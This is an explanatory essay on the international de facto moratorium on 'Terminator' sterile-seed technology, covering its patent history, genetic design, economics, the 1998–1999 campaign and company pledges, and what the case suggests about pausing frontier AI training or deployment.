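# The International Moratorium on Terminator Seeds and What It Implies for Pausing Frontier AI

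## What was halted, and the terms needed to follow the story

On 3 March 1998 the US patent office granted a cotton-seed company, Delta and Pine Land, and the US Department of Agriculture a patent on a way to make crops whose harvested seed would not germinate. Campaigners named the invention "Terminator". In 1999 leading seed companies promised not to sell such seed. In May 2000 the governments that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty on conserving and using biological diversity, recommended that no member approve the technology for field tests or sale until it had met strict scientific conditions. They reaffirmed the recommendation in 2006 and have not withdrawn it. As of December 2026 nobody has brought such seed to market.

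In those twenty-six years, no product has appeared, and no binding treaty rule has prohibited one. Advocates of a pause on advanced AI would like such a precedent. Whether this case is one depends on details that the word "moratorium" usually doesn't convey, starting with what the seed was meant to stop farmers from doing.

### Saved seed

Saved seed is seed that a grower keeps from one harvest and plants for the next, instead of buying it. It costs the farmer no cash, and it is of a variety the farmer already knows. For a company that breeds new varieties it is a lost sale. A wheat or soybean plant passes on its traits more or less unchanged, so one purchase can, as far as the biology goes, supply a farm for years. (Hybrid seed is different. Its offspring do not breed true, so farmers who grow hybrids already buy every season, and sterility would have changed little for them.)

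How much seed farmers save is less clear than the debate suggests. A common claim is that farmers in developing countries save 80 to 90 percent of the seed they plant. *Seed systems smallholder farmers use* (McGuire and Sperling, 2016) drew on 9,660 observations from six countries and 40 crops, and found that smallholders got 90.2 percent of their seed from informal sources. But informal sources include local markets, relatives and neighbours as well as the farmer's own store. About half of the informal seed came from markets, so saving, gifts and swaps together supplied less than half of all seed. *Literature on the effects of national seed and agriculture policies* gives a lower estimate of 60 to 80 percent, which also combines saved seed with seed from exchanges, community seed banks and food markets.

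So the popular figure describes the whole informal seed supply and overstates how much seed farmers save from their own harvests. Sterile seed could still harm farmers who buy at market, and their position may even be worse than that of farmers who save their own. Much of what they buy to plant is someone else's harvest, sold as grain or seed from the same stall. A farmer who bought sterile seed from a company would presumably know it, but one who bought its offspring at a village market might not find out until it failed to sprout.

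A genetic use restriction technology (GURT) is a genetic modification that stops a grower from reusing a seed or one of its traits without the supplier's consent. A variety-level GURT (V-GURT), which campaigners call "Terminator", makes the harvested seed sterile. With a trait-level GURT (T-GURT), saved seed still grows, but a valuable trait, such as pest resistance, works only if the farmer applies a particular chemical. Both rely on inserted genes that an outside trigger switches on or off.

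Public anger was mostly about V-GURTs. The treaty recommendation, in the CBD's *COP 5 Decision V/5*, is wider. It concerns products that incorporate GURTs in general, and the decision names both forms elsewhere.

### How the treaty works

The CBD opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 and came into force at the end of 1993. The states that have ratified or otherwise joined it are called its parties. The United Nations' *Convention on Biological Diversity* status list shows 196 of them, counting the European Union. The United States signed on 4 June 1993, the last day the convention was open for signature, but never ratified it and so is not a party.

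The parties govern the treaty through a Conference of the Parties (COP), which meets about every two years. The meetings are numbered, so COP5 is the fifth, held in Nairobi from 15 to 26 May 2000. Much of the preparation falls to the Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice (SBSTTA), which sends recommendations to the COP for decision. According to the CBD secretariat, SBSTTA consists of government representatives with expertise in the relevant fields, while scientists, indigenous peoples' groups, other organisations and non-member governments attend as observers.

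The COP adopts decisions by consensus because the parties have not agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance. The CBD's *Rules of Procedure* contain a sentence that would let a two-thirds majority decide such matters once every effort at consensus has failed, but it is still in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. In practice, the COP therefore adopts a text only when no party objects. A single government can block a decision or the repeal of one already adopted, including the terminator seed recommendation, which has lasted a quarter of a century.

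The need for consensus also affects how decisions are worded. At COP17, in Yerevan in October 2026, the hardest fight was over which countries should pay for conservation. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the dispute ended in a text that Kenya said had "no major winner or loser". A decision also needs two-thirds of the parties present, or 131 of the 196. COP16 in Colombia ran so late that it lost its quorum, and the talks had to resume in Rome months later.

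States outside the treaty may attend as observers and speak if the president invites them, but they cannot vote. Qualified non-governmental bodies can attend on similar terms. The United States is outside the treaty, so it had no vote on the seed recommendation and the recommendation is not addressed to it, even though its agriculture department shared the patent.

The parties can produce two different kinds of text. One is a protocol, a separate treaty attached to the parent treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it. The CBD's best-known example is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governs the movement of living genetically modified organisms across borders. Negotiators adopted it in January 2000, and it opened for signature in Nairobi on 15 May, the first day of the same meeting that produced the seed recommendation. It came into force in September 2003, after the fiftieth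 ratification. CBD's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* lists 173 members, and the United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina are not among them. The parties therefore had a way to make binding law when they met in Nairobi, but a protocol could take years to come into force and leave some countries out.

A COP decision applies to every party as soon as it is adopted, without ratification, but it is not binding. The seed recommendation is one paragraph of such a decision, a long text on farm biodiversity. Four of the decision's eleven paragraphs on GURTs, all requests for studies or reports, are now labeled "retired", but the paragraph on approvals is not.

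*Emerging Technologies in Biodiversity Governance* (2022) rejects the word "moratorium" for a similar CBD decision of 2010 on geoengineering, meaning large-scale interference with the climate. The chapter's main reason is that the COP has no authority to issue binding rules, which applies equally to the decision on seeds. It also points out that the geoengineering text only "invites" governments to consider some guidance. The seed text is firmer, since it recommends that parties should not approve the products. The usual compromise is "de facto moratorium", a halt that exists in practice although no binding rule forbids the activity. The term is fair as long as nobody takes it to explain why the halt continues.

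A non-binding decision can still have legal effect. Wiersema (2009), in *The New International Law-Makers?*, argues that decisions a COP reaches by consensus can influence what a treaty's existing obligations require, though they mean little apart from those obligations. The seed decision recalls one such obligation, Article 8(g) of the CBD, which calls on parties to regulate or control the risks of living modified organisms. This gives some basis for arguing that a government would break the treaty by approving sterile seed without any assessment, though the case would be hard to win.

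### Four stages at which a technology can be stopped

People who say that a technology "was stopped" can mean very different things, and the later comparison with AI depends on keeping them apart. It helps to divide a technology's path into four stages:

1. Research, meaning work inside laboratories and closed greenhouses, up to and including the first working example.
2. Testing outside the laboratory, which for a crop means a field trial.
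3. Sale.
4. Use by whoever buys the product.

The seed recommendation applies to the second and third stages. It asks governments not to approve field tests until scientific data can justify them, and not to approve commercial use until strictly controlled assessments have covered the ecological, social and health effects. It does not restrict research and asks for more of it, inviting parties to submit assessments that go down to the genetic constructs involved and the chemicals that trigger them. It places no duty on farmers, who cannot plant the seeds unless someone sells them. The companies' 1999 promises were about the third stage, sale.

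The recommendation is addressed to governments as issuers of permits, so it has force only where a company needs a permit. It covers a whole class of products, whereas some governments later pressed for case-by-case assessment, in which a regulator judges each application on its own risks.

### The AI terms, on the same stages

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier this year may be ordinary the next. The definition of a V-GURT doesn't shift in this way, because whether a seed germinates doesn't depend on other seeds. Because the definition of frontier AI is relative, anyone who wants to halt it must choose a cutoff and say whether the cutoff will change. One candidate is a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which rules apply to a model.

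Developers create a model by training it, which means running enormous quantities of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting it along the way. A training pause halts the creation of more capable models. A deployment pause halts the release or use of models above some level, while research and training may continue. Proposals for "a pause" do not always specify which kind.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not it later releases the model to the public. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to write the company's software or run its experiments.

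| Stage | Sterile seed | The recommendation of 2000 | Nearest AI equivalent | Pause that would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Laboratory and greenhouse work, including the first sterile plants | No halt; invites studies | Experiments, and the training of a new model | Training pause (for the training of more capable models) |
| Testing outside the laboratory | Field trials | No approval until data justify it | Trials with selected outside users | Deployment pause |
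| Sale | Seed on the market | No approval until assessments are complete | Public release or paid access | Deployment pause |
| Use | Farmers planting the seed | Not addressed | Use by customers; internal deployment | Deployment pause, if its terms cover use as well as release |

The table puts internal deployment in the bottom row because it is a kind of use, but it can happen before the activities in the two rows above, or without them. Sterile seed has no close parallel to this. Its commercial purpose was to make growers buy seed again, so it could not serve that purpose without growers. A model can be useful to its maker on the day training ends. A deployment pause that covers only public release therefore leaves a large activity untouched, and readers of any proposal have to check whether it also covers internal use.

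The top row fits loosely too. Training is grouped with research because both create the new technology, though a frontier training run is a far bigger industrial undertaking than growing sterile tobacco in a greenhouse. The row does show that the seed recommendation included nothing like a training pause, since the parties never asked anyone to stop making sterile plants in laboratories.

The stages also differ in how easily outsiders can observe them, which affects verification, or how one party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Many people must handle a commercial seed before it makes any money, while an experiment in a closed greenhouse can involve only the people who run it.

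### The question

Did the moratorium keep sterile seed off the market, and if so, did it work through causes that frontier AI shares?

It is hard to tell whether the moratorium stopped terminator seeds, because the chronology fits several accounts. The companies made their promises a year before the parties met in Nairobi. The United States, where the inventors worked, has never belonged to the treaty, and the recommendation isn't binding even on the parties that adopted it. It may still have stopped the seeds by giving regulators a reason to refuse approval and companies a reason not to seek it. Or the companies may have already lost interest, or the seeds may never have worked well enough to be worth a fight. These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about what should have happened in countries with and without their own bans, and about what companies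 should have done with their patents.

The second half depends on which explanation holds up. If companies held back because they feared losing customers, for instance, the pressure applied at the point of sale. Similar pressure might deter a company from releasing an AI model without deterring it from training one.

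## How seed sterility was engineered and why companies wanted it, to March 1998

Work on sterile seed began in 1993, according to *Technology Protection System* (1999), an article from the International Cotton Advisory Committee (ICAC), an association of governments. The partners were Delta and Pine Land, the world's largest cotton-seed company, and US Department of Agriculture (USDA) scientists in Lubbock, Texas. They applied for a patent in August 1994 and again, with additions, in June 1995. The patent office granted the second application in March 1998 as *Control of plant gene expression* (1998), by Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues.

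In their patent, Oliver and colleagues describe a general way to switch on a chosen gene in plants grown from treated seed. They mention drought resistance, insect resistance and flowering time as possible uses, but they work out sterile seed in the most detail.

### The four parts

A gene has a coding sequence, which specifies a protein, and a promoter, a stretch of DNA in front of it that determines when and where the cell makes that protein. Genetic engineers can take the promoter from one gene and attach it to another. The sterility system depends on doing this several times over, and it has four parts:

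1. A lethal gene. The inventors preferred one from soapwort, a flowering plant, whose protein stops a cell from making any proteins at all. They joined it to a cotton promoter that becomes active only in the last stage of seed development.
2. A blocking sequence. This piece of DNA lies between the promoter and the lethal gene and keeps the one from activating the other. A short excision site marks each end of it.
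3. A recombinase gene. A recombinase is an enzyme that recognises the two excision sites, cuts out whatever lies between them and joins up the loose ends. The inventors' choice, called Cre, comes from a virus that infects bacteria.
4. A repressor gene. Its protein attaches to the promoter of the recombinase gene and keeps that gene off. The antibiotic tetracycline stops the protein from attaching, so a dose of tetracycline turns the recombinase on.

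The late timing in the first part protects the crop's value. Cotton fibre grows out of the seed coat, and processors crush the seed for oil and animal feed, so a seed that died young would be worth little to the farmer. Crouch (1998), in *How the Terminator Terminates*, makes this point in what is still the clearest account of the system for non-scientists. (Crouch, a biologist at Indiana University, opposed the technology.)

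Oliver and colleagues also used the repressor gene itself as the blocking sequence, so when the recombinase cuts out the block, it removes the repressor too. The plant then cannot switch the recombinase off again, and every cell descended from the altered one inherits the change.

Most parts of the invention were already known. The European version of the patent, which Oliver and colleagues (2005) obtained seven years after the American one, cites 1992 experiments in which researchers used bacterial toxins to kill embryos in the seeds of oilseed rape, tobacco and thale cress, and a 1994 experiment that used Cre to activate a gene in seeds. In an annex to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Consequences of the Use of the New Technology for the Control of Plant Gene Expression* (1999), Richard Jefferson and four other experts judged that almost any graduate student in molecular biology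 could build a gene that made a plant kill its own seeds. Such a gene is useless on its own, since it also kills the seed that the breeder needs. The patent added a way to delay the killing until after the sale.

### One batch of seed

A breeder who starts with a few cotton plants carrying all four parts has to multiply them for at least three generations, according to ICAC, to produce enough seed to sell to farmers. Nobody applies tetracycline during those years, so the repressor keeps the recombinase off, the block stays in place, and each generation produces fertile seed.

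Shortly before sale, the company soaks the seed in a weak solution of tetracycline. The recombinase forms and cuts out the block. The lethal gene now sits directly behind its promoter but stays off for now, because that promoter is inactive in a seedling.

The farmer sows the seed and gets a normal crop. Months later, as the new seeds finish ripening, the promoter becomes active and the soapwort protein kills the embryo inside each one. The farmer can sell the fibre and the seed as usual, but the seed will not grow if it is sown.

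The soak is the delicate step because the tetracycline has to reach one particular layer of cells in the embryo's growing tip, from which the plant will later form its egg and pollen cells. If the recombinase works only in the rest of the seedling, the plant will still set fertile seed. When the inventors applied for the patent, they had shown that a red dye with molecules about the size of tetracycline's would penetrate an entire cotton seed. They were still testing tetracycline itself, in tobacco seeds carrying a harmless marker gene.

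They planned to use at most 5 milligrams per litre, so a thousand litres of solution would contain 5 grams of antibiotic. The water was probably a bigger problem than the amount of antibiotic. Seed that has taken up water begins to germinate, so a company treating seed by the tonne would have had to either dry it again without harming it or plant it quickly.

### If the soak misses five seeds in a hundred

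Now suppose the treatment works in only 95 of every 100 seeds. The other five grow into plants that look like the rest, but their repressors are intact and their seed is fertile. If the crop pollinates itself, about 5 percent of the harvest will sprout. (Cross-pollination lowers the figure, because a seed dies if either parent passes on an activated lethal gene. With completely random pollination only about a quarter of one percent would survive. ICAC notes that cotton in most countries behaves like a self-pollinating crop, so 5 percent is the better guide.)

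That would still protect the company's sales for one season, because a farmer who sowed the harvest would get only one plant for every twenty expected.

The survivors are a bigger problem. They all descend from untreated plants, so they still have working repressors and will produce fertile seed. If each survivor yields 50 seeds, a person who sows 100 saved seeds will get five plants and then 250 fertile seeds, enough to sow the plot twice. Few farmers would give up most of a season's income for this, but a seed dealer could do it once, on a small plot, and have a fertile version of the variety permanently. A sterility system therefore has to work in very nearly every seed to protect a valuable variety for more than a year or two.

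The patent also describes a version that needs no chemical. One parent line carries the blocked lethal gene, the other carries the recombinase, and crossing the lines combines both in the offspring. These plants have only one copy of the lethal gene, though, so by the ordinary rules of inheritance about a quarter of their self-pollinated seed won't receive it. The CBD's experts saw little advantage in this version over existing hybrids.

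### Earlier switches, and traits that a farmer can turn on

Other companies had been working on chemical control of plant genes for years. Oliver and colleagues cite an August 1990 international patent application, "Gene Switch", for a promoter that a chemical turns on. They also discuss a February 1994 application, WO 94/03619, from the British agrochemical company Zeneca, which shares two inventors with the earlier one.

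The Zeneca application reversed the American design, so that the chemical kept the plant growing and its absence disrupted growth. In a release of 14 January 1999, the campaign group now called ETC Group described a version in which the plant carries a gene for a cell-killing enzyme, and two other genes block it while the chemical is present (ETC Group 1999). The protection wears off, so the grower has to keep applying the chemical. Delta and Pine Land's system needed only one treatment, which the company would apply itself.

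Both designs control the whole plant, which makes them V-GURTs. Zeneca's patents also outlined a T-GURT, in which a chemical activates only the promoter of an added trait, such as insect resistance. A farmer who expects heavy insect damage can buy the activator, and otherwise leave the trait off.

A T-GURT needs a switch that resets with each generation, such as a promoter that responds directly to a chemical. The switch in the 1998 patent is unsuitable because its recombinase permanently cuts out the block in front of a gene. If a resistance gene were switched on this way, the next generation would inherit the active gene, and the farmer would have the resistance without paying for it.

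The CBD's experts viewed T-GURTs more favorably than V-GURTs. They thought T-GURTs could give more choice to farmers who could get the seed, and might partly reconcile public and private priorities in farming. They expected the two to take about as long to develop, since both depend on reliable chemical control of genes. With a T-GURT, a company can charge farmers each year for the activator instead of the seed, which would suit a firm already selling farm chemicals.

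### What a company loses to saved seed

Most commercial maize growers already bought new seed every year, because they planted hybrids, which are crosses between two inbred lines, and seed saved from a hybrid crop yields far less. Seed companies mostly lacked this protection for cotton, soybean, wheat and rice, because hybrids of those crops were costly or hard to make. Economists see seed sterility as an attempt to extend yearly seed sales to other crops. *The development impact of genetic use restriction technologies*, by Goeschl and Swanson, for example, bases its forecast of sterility's effects on the record of hybrid crops.

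No one had exact figures for how much seed farmers in rich countries saved. ETC Group's *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998), published under the group's former name, Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), passes on rough estimates. Farmers planted saved seed in 20 to 30 percent of soybean fields in the US Midwest and for up to half of the soybeans in the South, and many North American wheat growers bought new seed only once every four or five years.

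Seed saving limited Delta and Pine Land's own sales. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2000), says that farmers planted its Paymaster varieties on about 80 percent of the cotton land in the High Plains of Texas and Oklahoma, some four to five million acres. The company had sold only part of that seed, and farmers had saved much of the rest.

Suppose a farm sows 100 bags of seed a year, buying new seed one year in four and using saved seed in the other three. At invented prices, new seed costs $20 a bag and saved seed costs $8, counting cleaning, storage and what the grain would have sold for.

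| Over four years | Farmer buys one year in four | Sterile seed at $20 a bag | Sterile seed at $11 a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags bought | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Bags saved | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Farmer's total seed cost | $4,400 | $8,000 | $4,400 |
| Company's sales | $2,000 | $8,000 | $4,400 |
| Company's profit, if each bag costs $8 to produce | $1,200 | $4,800 | $1,200 |

Sterility would win back the three sales the company loses for every one it makes, but it would quadruple revenue only if the farmer had no alternative, which is the assumption behind the second column of figures. A farmer who can still buy an equally good fertile variety won't pay more than $4,400 over the four years, or $11 a bag for sterile seed. At that price the company sells four times as much seed for the same profit.

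On these assumptions, sterility earns a company nothing extra on a variety that has good fertile rivals. It is profitable if the seed contains something valuable that farmers can't get elsewhere, or if saved seed would otherwise spread to neighbours, so that one purchase replaces dozens. Genetically engineered crops of the 1990s met both conditions. According to ICAC, US cotton growers were paying $80 a hectare every year for a gene that protects the plant from caterpillars, and the plant passes that gene on to its seed. American growers signed contracts promising not to replant the seed, but ICAC observed that in countries of smallholdings a company would have needed such contracts with millions of farmers.

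Crouch points out another attraction of seed sterility. A rival breeder can recover useful genes from a hybrid's living offspring, but would find it much harder to get them from dead seed.

### The reasons that the company and the government gave

Delta and Pine Land's annual report says sterility could control "brown bagging", the unauthorised planting of saved seed from protected varieties, by making the practice pointless. It adds that the patent could open large markets abroad for genetically engineered seed in crops whose seed farmers currently save. Murray Robinson, the company's president, told RAFI that the company expected the biggest effects in "markets or countries where patent laws are weak or non-existent".

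The government's reasons were much the same. Willard Phelps, a USDA spokesman, said the aim was to raise the value of seed owned by American companies and "to open up new markets in Second and Third World countries". USDA wanted many companies to have licences. Melvin Oliver, a molecular biologist and the main inventor, said, "My main interest is the protection of American technology." These quotations come from RAFI, which soon led the campaign against the patent, but they agree with what the company told its investors.

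The industry also argued that farmers would gain. In June 1998 Harry Collins, Delta and Pine Land's vice-president for technology transfer, called saving seed a "gross disadvantage" to Third World farmers because it locked them into obsolete varieties, according to EcoNexus' campaign page *The Threat to World Food Security*. Collins and Krueger later made the case more fully in *Potential Impact of GURTs on Smallholder Farmers, Indigenous & Local Communities*, written for the International Seed Federation. They argue that companies neglect crops whose seed farmers can copy, so protection would bring more breeding, competition and varieties. As evidence they cite Bangladesh, where farmers adopted hybrid rice in 1999, in many cases got yields over 30 percent higher, and were willing to buy seed every year.

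The rice example shows that poor farmers will pay each year for seed that yields more, but that is only half of the argument. In a hybrid, the same cross raises yield and makes replanted seed perform poorly, whereas sterility adds nothing to yield. Sterility benefits farmers only if companies spend the extra income on better varieties for them. The CBD's experts found the companies' motive clear but thought the claim of wider public benefit, especially for the rural poor, needed "much more substantiation".

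### Sterility as containment

A second argument for sterile seed was that it would keep modified genes from spreading. The industry relied on this argument more heavily later, but had made it before the public outcry. The 1994 Zeneca application proposed chemical dependence as a way to stop crops from escaping into the wild, and Oliver and colleagues list escape and accidental reseeding among the things their system would prevent.

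When pollen from a treated plant fertilises a wild relative, the resulting seed inherits an active lethal gene and dies, so the other modified genes aren't passed on. Grain that falls in the field also can't come up as a weed the next year.

However, the system does nothing until the company treats the seed by soaking it. The plants grown to multiply the seed before then are fully fertile, and any grown outdoors shed pollen carrying the modified genes, including the lethal gene, which is still blocked. Plants from seeds that the soak fails to activate are also fertile and can spread the same genes. With a 95 percent success rate, a field of 100,000 plants would contain 5,000 fertile ones. Plant cells also sometimes shut down inserted genes unpredictably, and a seed that shut down its lethal gene would survive with all its other modifications.

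Containment is a harder standard to meet than protecting sales, because a company can tolerate losing a few customers, but a gene that helps a weed survive may become established after only a few escapes.

When the containment works, it kills seed on other people's land. Pollen that drifts into a neighbour's field produces seeds that look healthy but are dead, and a neighbour who saves seed finds out only after sowing. The realistic harm is a patchy crop, with losses that depend on how freely the crop cross-pollinates. Crouch explains that the damage would normally stop after one generation because dead seeds have no offspring to pass the gene on. ICAC therefore went too far when it warned that drifting pollen could start an "epidemic of crop sterility", in an article that elsewhere welcomed sterility as a protection for wild species.

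The CBD's experts thought the containment argument could have substantial merit if the sterility system was good enough to be commercially viable. They asked for greenhouse and field data from different environments, which nobody had.

### How far the work had got

Despite its confident tone, the patent does not show that the complete system worked. Oliver and colleagues report building the separate pieces of DNA and putting several of them into tobacco and cotton. They describe plants with the complete system in the future tense, saying that the plants "will be crossed" and the offspring "will be grown to maturity". The patent includes plans for germination tests in greenhouses and fields but no results from them. This is normal, since a patent can cover an invention before anyone has a finished product.

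Press coverage blurred the difference between a technology that worked and one still being tested. In March 1998, Oliver told RAFI that the technology was still in development and being tested in cotton and tobacco. In July, The Christian Science Monitor's *Plants Without Seeds Challenge Historic Farming Practices* (1998) reported that it worked, though so far only in those two plants.

In April 1999, Jefferson and colleagues wrote that no GURT of any kind had yet been "reduced to practice", a patent-law term for making an invention work. They expected none on the market for at least five years. They doubted that this particular design would ever be robust, reliable or cheap enough for the seed industry without new methods of controlling genes, but thought that better designs, already under development at several large companies, might succeed.

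ICAC's March 1999 forecast was more optimistic, at under five years and perhaps only two or three. It deserves less weight because it rested partly on the companies' own confidence. By November 2000, Delta and Pine Land itself was more guarded, telling investors that the technology needed further development and would not be commercially available for several years.

Some years after the patent, Collins and Krueger reported that researchers had proved the concept for some GURT systems in test species, in laboratories and greenhouses, but that no one had released a GURT plant of any crop species for field testing. Their account is the best evidence of how undeveloped the technology still was, because they had good reason to present it as promising. The companies that promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seed were therefore giving up a product they did not yet have.

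## The campaign against sterile seeds and the companies' promises, 1998–1999

The Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), the farmers' advocacy group that became ETC Group in 2001, made the first public attack on the patent on 29 March 1998, 26 days after the US government granted it. Its press release was about who controls seed, and did not mention whether sterile seed was safe to eat or might spread. RAFI warned that farmers would lose an "age-old right", and estimated that up to 1.4 billion poor farmers in the South relied mainly on seed they saved or exchanged with neighbours. It also objected that American taxpayers had paid for the research.

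Monsanto, then the world's second-largest maker of farm chemicals, owned only a minor stake in Delta and Pine Land, but RAFI drew attention to it as the company that already policed seed saving. Monsanto made buyers of its patented seed sign away the right to replant it, had hired Pinkerton investigators to find growers who replanted anyway, and had reportedly taken legal action against more than 100 of them. In May 1998 it bid for all of Delta and Pine Land, which gave the campaign an opponent that newspaper readers had heard of.

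The March release doesn't use the name "Terminator", but RAFI coined it shortly afterwards, according to Green Left's *New patents for terminator seeds* (1999). The technology's inventors preferred "Technology Protection System". Exactly a year after its first release, RAFI introduced a second name, "Traitor technology", for T-GURTs, but it never became as widely used.

The campaign sometimes overstated Delta and Pine Land's tie to Monsanto. RAFI (1998) called the company a Monsanto subsidiary in October of that year, and Green Left did the same a few months later, but the merger was still pending on both dates.

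### What the campaign got right and wrong

The best check on RAFI's claims is the expert paper that Jefferson and four colleagues wrote for the Convention on Biological Diversity in April 1999. They were also sceptical of the industry's case.

They shared RAFI's concern about dependence, though more for countries than for the poorest farmers. A country that came to rely on sterile varieties would depend on a few commercial suppliers, and war, civil disorder or a natural disaster could cut it off from them. They thought this might be the greatest risk to food security. Hybrids create some dependence too, but a farmer cut off from the supplier can still sow saved hybrid seed and get a poor crop, whereas saved sterile seed gives no crop at all.

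They also took seriously the loss of farmers' own plant breeding. In much of the world, farmers cross bought varieties with local ones and keep the best offspring, which over time produces new local varieties. Farmers can't do this if the bought varieties produce only seed that won't grow.

RAFI's figure of 1.4 billion farmers is harder to defend as a count of people at risk. Jefferson and colleagues doubted that companies would breed sterile varieties for subsistence farmers, who have little money and often work poor soils that commercial varieties don't suit. They worried more about farmers who grow partly for the market and partly for themselves, and who would probably take up such seed sooner. (They did add that some companies had talked of moving towards the subsistence market.)

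The industry replied that nobody would have to buy the seed. That is a fair reply where farmers have a real choice, but the experts gave several reasons why they might not. Some governments lend to farmers only if they use a prescribed package of inputs. Public breeding programmes, which had often supplied the alternative, were shrinking, and a handful of firms were buying up the seed companies. RAFI's claim that wide adoption would make seed saving impossible therefore also assumed that good fertile varieties would disappear from the market. That assumption wasn't absurd in 1999, but it depended on competition policy and public spending as much as on the gene itself.

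The fear that sterility would spread from field to field was mostly wrong, because dead seed has no descendants. E Magazine's *Terminator III*, written for an environmentalist readership, says plainly that "Sterility does not spread." The experts compared the likely damage to a neighbour's crop with that from drifting herbicide. They also considered whether the genes might travel further if a plant temporarily silenced the lethal gene and passed it on with a useful trait. If the gene became active again, it would kill the plants that carried it, and the experts thought serious consequences unlikely. They still wanted data, because they found the subject "highly contentious and emotive".

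RAFI wanted USDA to abandon the patent, and in May 1999 it called for a ban on all such patents. This demand might have backfired, because a patent only entitles its owner to stop others from using an invention. The experts pointed out that if a court struck this one down, any company could use the method for free. A government that wanted to keep sterile seed out of its fields would have to restrict the seed itself.

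The campaign also said little about using sterility to contain modified genes. In a December 1999 letter to Nature, two researchers in Leeds complained that people were welcoming the end of a technology that might have kept modified crops from spreading (Jackson and Inglehearn, 1999). Their complaint had some merit, although the containment would have been imperfect for the reasons Jefferson and colleagues gave.

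### How the opposition widened

By RAFI's count, more than 10,000 people in 71 countries wrote letters of protest to USDA and to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Rejection by plant breeders was more damaging. The Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR) ran 16 public research centres that bred crops for poor farmers, and those centres used and defended genetic engineering. On 30 October 1998, at the World Bank in Washington, CGIAR decided that its centres would not put "any genetic systems designed to prevent seed germination" into their breeding material. RAFI's *CGIAR Adopts "No Terminator" Policy* (1998) called the decision courageous, and RAFI had already pointed out that CGIAR's biggest long-term donor was the US government, whose agriculture department co-owned the patent.

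The CGIAR gave five reasons: unintended spread through pollen, the chance that somebody would sell or swap seed that wouldn't germinate for planting, the importance of saved seed to poor farmers, harm to genetic diversity, and the value of farmers' own selection and breeding. The experts showed six months later that the first reason was the weakest, but the decision didn't depend on it. The centres gave up little by adopting the policy, since they had no seed sales to protect, and they could still work on T-GURTs because it covered only sterility. The policy mattered because the CGIAR favoured biotechnology and knew more than any company about breeding for the poor, and it had considered sterile seed and found no use for it.

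Governments moved more cautiously. On 10 November 1998 the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, joined China in introducing a draft resolution at the UN General Assembly that named "terminator" technologies. In the passage it eventually adopted, the Assembly asked governments only to study and monitor "new technologies" that might harm biodiversity and affect farmers.

The American environmental writer Meadows (1999) reported in March that rural people in India were burning Monsanto's test plots of modified cotton in a campaign called "Operation Cremate Monsanto". The plots were very unlikely to have contained sterile seed, since Jefferson and colleagues knew of no working example a month later.

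The Indian government also pressed for a moratorium, alongside Norway, Ecuador, Côte d'Ivoire and others, at a meeting of the treaty's scientific advisers in Montreal in June 1999, according to RAFI's *Biodiversity Convention's Terminator Decision Fails Biodiversity and Fails Farmers* (1999). Vidal (1999) reported in The Guardian that by that autumn India and Zimbabwe had "effectively banned" the technology. Zimbabwe's ban is doubtful, because Purdue News' *Terminator tussle* (2002) names India as the only country with one.

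### Conway and the Monsanto board

Monsanto made its first concession in April 1999. It called for an independent review of all "gene protection systems", its term for GURTs of both kinds, and promised not to sell any of them until the review was complete and the company had responded to the issues raised.

In June Monsanto's directors heard from Gordon Conway, an agricultural ecologist and president of the Rockefeller Foundation. (Vidal dates the meeting to 14 July, but Monsanto's own letter dates it to June.) Conway's foundation had spent $100 million on engineering better rice for the developing world. He told the board that modified crops could do a great deal to feed people, but that the benefits might never arrive unless Monsanto won back public trust. Hileman (1999) reported in Chemical & Engineering News that Conway asked the company to "disavow" sterile seed, because millions of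 subsistence farmers should not have to depend on a dozen or so multinationals for their living.

Conway also wanted Monsanto to support labelling modified food and to stop using antibiotic-resistance genes as markers. In *Genetically Modified Crops*, he added that in poor countries the big seed companies should rely on plant variety protection, a milder form of ownership than a patent, and that they should donate useful technologies. He also called for a global public dialogue in which developing countries take part as equals.

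Within hours of the meeting, the foundation sent the press a list of its demands, so the board could not treat the advice as private. Lambrecht (1999) wrote in the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, Monsanto's home-town paper, that Conway had a habit of lecturing industry leaders and then irritating them with a press release.

### What each company promised

AstraZeneca acted before Monsanto. On 24 February 1999 the research director of Zeneca, as the company was then called, wrote that it was "not developing any system that would stop farmers growing second-generation seed" and had no intention of doing so. GMWatch's *Syngenta breaks promise on development of "Terminator" genetically modified plants* (2001) quotes the statement. It was unconditional, but it described only the company's current work and intentions and did not promise that they would stay the same. In June the company went further and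 told the treaty's secretariat that it would not commercialise seed sterility.

Zeneca had also said in February that it gave up work on sterility in 1992. In a release carried by Pesticide Action Network's *Monsanto Won't Commercialize Terminator*, RAFI replied that ExSeed, a joint venture between AstraZeneca and Iowa State University, had obtained a seed-sterility patent in 1997 on a claim made in 1995. The patent casts doubt on Zeneca's account of its past work, but it doesn't show that the company broke its promise, which it made two years after the patent was obtained.

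T-GURTs were the bigger gap in the promises. RAFI reported that AstraZeneca field-tested chemically controlled traits in Britain in 1999, the year of both letters. Collins and Krueger, the industry writers, later said that nobody had field-tested a GURT in a crop, so the two sides were presumably counting different things. When AstraZeneca's successor, Syngenta, applied in 2001 to test a plant with a chemical switch at its site in Berkshire, campaigners accused it of breaking the 1999 promise. If the switch turned a single trait on and off, farmers could still have grown the second-generation seed, and the letter's wording would have allowed the trial.

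Monsanto's commitment is the better documented. Its chief executive made two separate promises in a letter to Conway on 4 October 1999, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President* (Shapiro, 1999).

The first promise was "not to commercialize sterile seed technologies". Shapiro made it unconditionally, regardless of what competitors did or whether the merger went through. He set no end date and made no exception for particular crops or countries.

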